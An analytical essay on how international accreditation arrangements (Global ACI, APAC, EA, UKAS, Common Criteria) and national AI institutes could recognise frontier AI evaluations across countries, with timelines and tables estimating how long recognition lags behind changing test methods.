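Under a mutual recognition arrangement, accreditation bodies inspect one another and agree to treat each other's accredited results as equally reliable. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one worldwide arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the other, mainly for certifiers. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, the two organizations decided in 2019 to merge and legally established their successor in 2024. The new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025 and has operated since 1 January 2026.

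The merger has not changed which results are recognized. A single arrangement covers everything the two old ones covered (IAF, 2026), and under Global ACI's *Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (2025), signatories kept their existing scopes and dates of approval. Regulators whose rules named ILAC or IAF do need to update the wording, and Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) explains how to cite the new arrangement.

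Regional groups do most of the inspecting (ILAC, 2022), including EA in Europe and the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC). Under APAC's procedures (APAC, 2026), a team drawn from other accreditation bodies reads the candidate's documents, visits its offices and watches its assessors at work in laboratories. A review panel checks the team's report, and a council of signatories decides. The team members work on time donated by their employers. UKAS says that a team of more than ten people spends at least a week on site when evaluating it.

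Re-evaluation happens every four years at UKAS, and at most every four years in APAC unless something significant changes sooner. A signatory that fails to correct serious problems can lose all or part of its recognition.

APAC says its signatories promise to regard one another's accreditation as equivalent to their own, accept the resulting reports for their own purposes, and encourage others in their economies to accept them. APAC's slogan for the goal is "tested/inspected/certified once, accepted everywhere". But the signatories are accreditation bodies, so the promises don't bind their countries' governments.

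### When recognition is immediate

The arrangement describes what it recognizes in very broad terms. In Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026), Lithuania's entry for ordinary testing is a single line, "Testing ISO/IEC 17025", with a date in 2018. It names no methods or fields of testing. The list of standards in APAC (2025) has one entry for testing laboratories besides ISO/IEC 17025 itself, a set of rules for anti-doping laboratories. It has dozens of entries for certifiers of management systems.

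A hacking test of an AI model would therefore need no new entry. If UKAS accredited an evaluator for such tests under ISO/IEC 17025, other signatories would have to treat the accreditation as equivalent to their own from the day it was granted.

Recognition can be this fast because nobody abroad checks the new activity first. UKAS passed its last peer evaluation in November 2024 and expects the next in November 2028. If it accredited its first frontier evaluator in January 2027, foreign accreditation bodies would treat the evaluator's results as reliable for 22 months before a scheduled peer team could review UKAS's assessment of it. The team would examine only a sample of UKAS's work, which might not include that assessment.

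Recognition abroad lags in less settled cases. The activity may need its own entry in the arrangement, the accreditation body may lack relevant experience or an agreed standard to assess against, or a foreign regulator may have to decide for itself whether to accept the result.

### How an arrangement takes in a new activity

APAC's procedures distinguish between a *main scope*, such as testing or inspection, and a *sub-scope* within it, such as one type of management system. A signatory can add a sub-scope by declaring that it has met the requirements, and peer evaluators check the claim at its next evaluation. Adding a main scope generally requires a peer evaluation first, with an application at least six months ahead. A signatory that has passed two consecutive evaluations needs to have accredited only one organization in the new scope. Others must have taken an organization through a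 full accreditation cycle, from application to renewal, which could take four or five years.

Practice varies more than these rules suggest. ISO published three standards in 2018 whose later histories are quite different.

| Standard | Subject | Progress toward recognition | Time from publication (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 45001 | Management of workplace health and safety | IAF extended its arrangement in 2019 | About 1 year |
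| ISO 14067 | Carbon footprint of products | IAF extended its arrangement in 2025; Global ACI recognized EA for it in April 2026 | 7 to 8 years |
| ISO 20387 | Biobanking, the storage of biological material for research | EA had not launched its arrangement by June 2026 | 8 years or more |

IAF (2019) and IAF (2025) record the two IAF extensions, the second of which was made by letter ballot. EA (2026) is the source for what follows. EA had trained evaluators and a working system for biobanking by 2023, but its arrangement was delayed until the standard became a harmonized European one in May 2025. The arrangement will start only once two members have passed peer evaluation. UKAS's evaluation in January 2026 ended with a favorable recommendation, and by the end of June EA had carried out six evaluations that covered biobanking.

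EA's delay with biobanking came from approvals, finding willing members and scheduling visits, not from the science of storing tissue samples. APAC had biobanking in its own list by September 2025, so the lag for the same standard differed by region. By contrast, ISO 45001 replaced a widely used British standard, so certifiers and customers were already waiting for it.

### The ISO/IEC 42001 timeline

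ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 (Bissell and Kolberg, *ISO/IEC 42001*, 2024), is the closest precedent in AI. It sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. Certifiers audit companies against these requirements but don't test any models.

Accreditation bodies also needed a standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) announced that August. In *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), the Singapore Accreditation Council said it would assess applicants against the final draft until ISO published the finished text. Canada's accreditation body had also accredited its first certifier by September 2025, according to Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (2025). BSI (2025)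 announced the first UKAS accreditation, and BSI (2026) reported another from ANAB.

| Date | Event | Months since publication (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 published | 0 |
| 17 February 2025 | Singapore opens an accreditation programme | 14 |
| By 5 August 2025 | ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, published | 20 |
| By 20 September 2025 | Both standards in APAC's list | 21 |
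| 17 November 2025 | First UKAS accreditation announced | 23 |
| 10 March 2026 | ANAB's accreditation of BSI announced | 27 |
| August 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001 still missing from ANAB's list of internationally recognized sub-scopes | 32 |

APAC added the standards by the date shown, possibly earlier. The last row comes from ANAB's *International Recognition*. EA didn't mention AI management systems among the sub-scopes for which it gained recognition in the first half of 2026, and it is unclear whether Global ACI's arrangement covers them. So a certifier accredited in Singapore may have had regional recognition for ISO/IEC 42001 before UKAS had accredited anyone for it. A certifier accredited by ANAB may still lack international recognition almost three years after the standard was published.

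UKAS took longer than Singapore for understandable reasons. It described a project with a technical advisory committee, outside experts, and witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more had applications under way. UKAS was working in a field that had a published standard, commercial demand, and certifiers that already knew how to audit management systems.

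BSI now holds three accreditations for the same standard, from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. One should be enough if mutual recognition worked perfectly. BSI may hold all three because it has separate companies in these countries, but its announcement presents them as an advantage, which suggests that some customers still care which accreditation body's mark is on the certificate.

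Testing could be faster than this because it is already in the arrangement, so an accreditation body doesn't have to wait for a new sub-scope. A laboratory can also use its own validated methods, whereas a certifier needs a published standard to certify against.

Recognition abroad could also be slower because no international standard yet describes how to test a generative AI system. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presented a proposal for one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, in April 2026. It would cover benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. ISO standards often take about three years to write. This one builds on Singapore's work on testing applications, so it may offer little guidance on testing whether a model can attack a network. Without a standard, each accreditation body would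 have to decide for itself what counts as a valid test, and foreign regulators would have less reason to assume that two bodies agreed.

### What foreign regulators still decide

A government can reject a foreign test report that its accreditation body accepts. According to the European Commission's *Guidance papers on accreditation* (2013), recognition between accreditation bodies takes place "at technical level", and public authorities make the final decision on reports from outside the EU. Where the law requires a test, they may refuse a report issued under a non-European accreditation, but not merely because the foreign accreditation body doesn't meet the EU's additional rules. DAkkS takes the stricter view that results gain mutual recognition only when a law or a contract refers to the arrangement between accreditation bodies.

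Inside the EU, national authorities must accept reports from laboratories accredited by any member state's accreditation body that has passed peer evaluation for the relevant activity. A laboratory must normally apply to its own country's body, but it may go to another if its own doesn't offer the service. A Dutch evaluator could therefore apply to Germany's body, DAkkS, if DAkkS accredited AI evaluators and the Dutch body did not, so one competent accreditation body might be enough to start the whole EU market.

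Governments can also agree to accept each other's designated laboratories. In 2013 the EU had such agreements with seven countries, including the United States and Japan, for listed categories of products. The agreements apply whether or not the foreign government used accreditation to choose the laboratories. Governments would have to negotiate a new category to cover AI evaluations.

Regulators will probably care more about an evaluator's conclusion than about the score behind it. EA published a document in 2026 on accrediting the opinions and interpretations that laboratories give under ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body could use it to cover an evaluator's conclusions. But a foreign regulator would then have to trust a judgment about danger as well as a measurement, and would probably want to see the reasoning.

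### Common Criteria

Governments have recognized one another's security certificates for IT products, a fast-moving technical field, since the late 1990s. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, which are rules for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About thirty countries accept these certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, though some of them don't issue any.

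The arrangement recognizes product certificates, not laboratories' competence, but its laboratories normally hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation too. Accrediting them still causes disagreement. EA reported holding a workshop in April 2026 because its members had several unresolved issues with the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, especially over how to define the scope of a laboratory's accreditation.

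Members don't recognize every certificate. The criteria define seven levels of assurance, from EAL1 to EAL7, each requiring a deeper examination than the one below. Under the original arrangement, members recognized certificates up to EAL4. The 2014 revision lowered the general limit to EAL2, at which the laboratory looks for weaknesses that an attacker with only basic skill and resources could exploit. Members recognize deeper evaluations only if they follow a *collaborative protection profile*, a set of requirements and tests that an international technical group has written for one type of product.

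The revision narrowed what members recognized to make results more comparable. Members were more willing to trust a foreign laboratory to run agreed tests than to use its own judgment. A smaller group of European countries, which knew one another's schemes better, continued to recognize EAL4 in general and higher levels for smart cards and similar devices.

Frontier evaluation would be awkward to fit into this pattern. Its agreed tests go out of date fastest, while deep, improvised elicitation depends on the evaluator's judgment. Members of an arrangement modeled on Common Criteria might recognize a finding that a model *can* do something, since another evaluator could repeat the demonstration, but not a finding that it can't.

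Updated products are the other difficulty, because a Common Criteria certificate applies to a named version in a named configuration. When a vendor changes the product, it can send the certification body an analysis of the security impact. If the change is minor, the body adds the new version to the certificate's record without a full evaluation. A major change requires re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results.

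This procedure doesn't account for attackers improving while the product stays the same. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency notes in its maintenance reports that it has not reassessed the product's resistance to attack. A vendor can ask for a separate reassessment against current attacks. Since 2019, certificates have also carried a five-year limit, after which they move to an archive unless the certification body renews them.

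Few changes to an AI model would qualify as minor, because further training can alter its behavior in ways its developer can't list in advance. The procedure would work better for changes to an evaluator's method. A changed scaffold setting could need only a short written analysis, while a new type of agent would need a fresh assessment. Five years is much too long for either a model or a method.

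### A new agent evaluation, step by step

Suppose that in January 2027 an unaccredited British evaluator finishes validating a test in which an agent must break into a simulated company network. The evaluator wants a regulator in another country to accept the results.

1. *January 2027.* The evaluator is competent and the test works on current models. It applies to UKAS, which has never accredited this type of work and sets up a project.
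2. *January 2028.* UKAS grants accreditation. The 12 months are an assumption, chosen between A2LA's average of about five months for new applicants and the 23 months that UKAS's first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation took.
3. *The same day.* Other signatories' accreditation bodies must treat the accreditation as equivalent to their own.
4. *July 2028.* The foreign regulator, whose rules don't mention the arrangement, decides to accept the results. The six months are also an assumption.
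5. *November 2028.* UKAS has its next peer evaluation, the first scheduled chance for foreign peers to examine how it assesses AI evaluators.

The lag is 18 months. At the pace Epoch AI recorded, about 11 new models would take the lead in that time. The first 12 months pass in Britain before there is anything to recognize, and recognition between accreditation bodies adds no further delay.

If methods have random working lives with a mean of *m* months, as in the earlier illustration, the share still working after a lag of *L* months is e^(−L/m). The table applies this to five starting points, allowing the same six months when a regulator has to decide.

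| Starting point | Months to accreditation | Months for the regulator | Total lag | Still working, mean life 14 months | Still working, mean life 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible scope covers the test, and the regulator's rules cite the arrangement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible scope covers the test, but the regulator must decide | 0 | 6 | 6 | 65% | 22% |
| Fixed scope needs an extension, and the regulator must decide | 6 | 6 | 12 | 42% | 5% |
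| New field, as in the example | 12 | 6 | 18 | 28% | 1% |
| New field, and UKAS waits for a published standard | 59 | 6 | 65 | 1% | 0% |

The last row is the sum of three years for ISO to write a standard and the 23 months UKAS needed after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. This total is probably too pessimistic, since an accreditation body could start from a draft, as Singapore did. But it shows how little an evaluator would gain from a rule against accrediting AI tests until an international standard exists.

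These figures describe the original test, which a good evaluator would have changed within 18 months. An evaluator accredited with a flexible scope could replace the test and keep its recognition. With a fixed scope, each replacement would mean a new wait for UKAS, and possibly for the regulator too. If every method lasted 14 months and every replacement took 12 months to gain acceptance, foreign regulators would have a working, recognized test for two months out of every 14.

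### Institutions, flexible scopes and dated reports

Supporters of mutual recognition could reasonably object that this compares the wrong things, because the arrangement recognizes institutions, which last longer than their methods. Lithuania's 2018 entry, for example, still covers tests invented since then, by design.

But a regulator reading a report on one model relies on one test, and institutional recognition doesn't help with that. Recognition also spreads mistakes. If UKAS's assessors accepted a containment set-up that the whole field wrongly believed was safe, as with AISI's internet access, every other signatory would have to treat the evaluator as equivalent to its own evaluators that same day. The reply therefore works where the home accreditation body checks methods often, but is much weaker where that body relies on peers abroad to notice problems.

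Recognizing flexible scopes would do more to reduce the lag. In principle this already happens, because neither EA's rules nor APAC's promise of equivalence makes an exception for them. In practice, some countries don't offer flexible scopes at all, as plant-health laboratories found, so their accreditation bodies would have to accept reports from foreign laboratories that have a freedom their own laboratories lack. A regulator may also insist on approving named tests, and any change too large for a flexible scope would still have to wait for an assessment at home. EA is writing guidance on flexible scopes for organizers of proficiency tests. This could matter for AI, because exercises that compare evaluators' results would have to change as often as the evaluators' methods do.

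Reports could instead carry their own validity dates, as Common Criteria certificates do. This would need no agreement between countries, and a regulator with no AI specialists could understand it. But nobody can predict when a method will fail. The developer, which in many cases pays the evaluator, would also benefit from a late date.

Conditions like those that Brundage and colleagues propose for live certification would be more accurate than a date, but foreign regulators would have to check whether the conditions still held, and most can't do that without help. The most practical option may be for the evaluator to state the newest model on which it confirmed that its method worked, and when. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires a report to give the date of the test. A foreign regulator that saw a confirmation from ten months and six leading models earlier would at least know to ask for a newer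 one.

### The network of national AI institutes

National AI institutes can exchange evidence without waiting for accreditation or an ISO standard. The British and American institutes signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024. That November they published a joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than a month after Anthropic released the model. They could work this fast because each had staff who could judge the other's methods, and neither had to convince an outside authority that the other was competent.

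The ten-member network could extend some of this to more countries. An institute that had tested a model could share its transcripts and scaffold as well as the score, so the others could check whether the method still worked, which an accreditation certificate doesn't let them do. Institutes could also tell their national accreditation bodies when a type of test had stopped working. Such a warning could reach all ten governments in a day, whereas an accreditation body is peer-evaluated only every four years. Institutes could supply technical experts for assessments as well.

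The network's members have not promised to accept one another's results. The network also has no equivalent of peer evaluation, in which outsiders inspect a member and can have its recognition suspended. Some members may lack the skill to run a test, in which case they could also be unable to judge another institute's test and would have to accept the result on trust.

The gap is wider outside the network, and China is not a member. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The report calls for coordinated evaluations with comparable evidence that is open to review, and for coordinated checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments.

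Private evaluators gain little from the network directly. It does not accredit them, and an institute's good opinion of METR or Apollo Research gives neither legal standing in another country. Most institutes are not regulators, so they can't accept a report on a regulator's behalf, and confidentiality agreements with developers may prevent them from sharing the details that a foreign authority would need. A private evaluator that wanted a foreign court or ministry to rely on its report would still need a law, contract or designation in that country. The regulator there could, however, ask its own institute whether the test was current before deciding, which might reduce the assumed six months to a few weeks in countries whose institute can answer.
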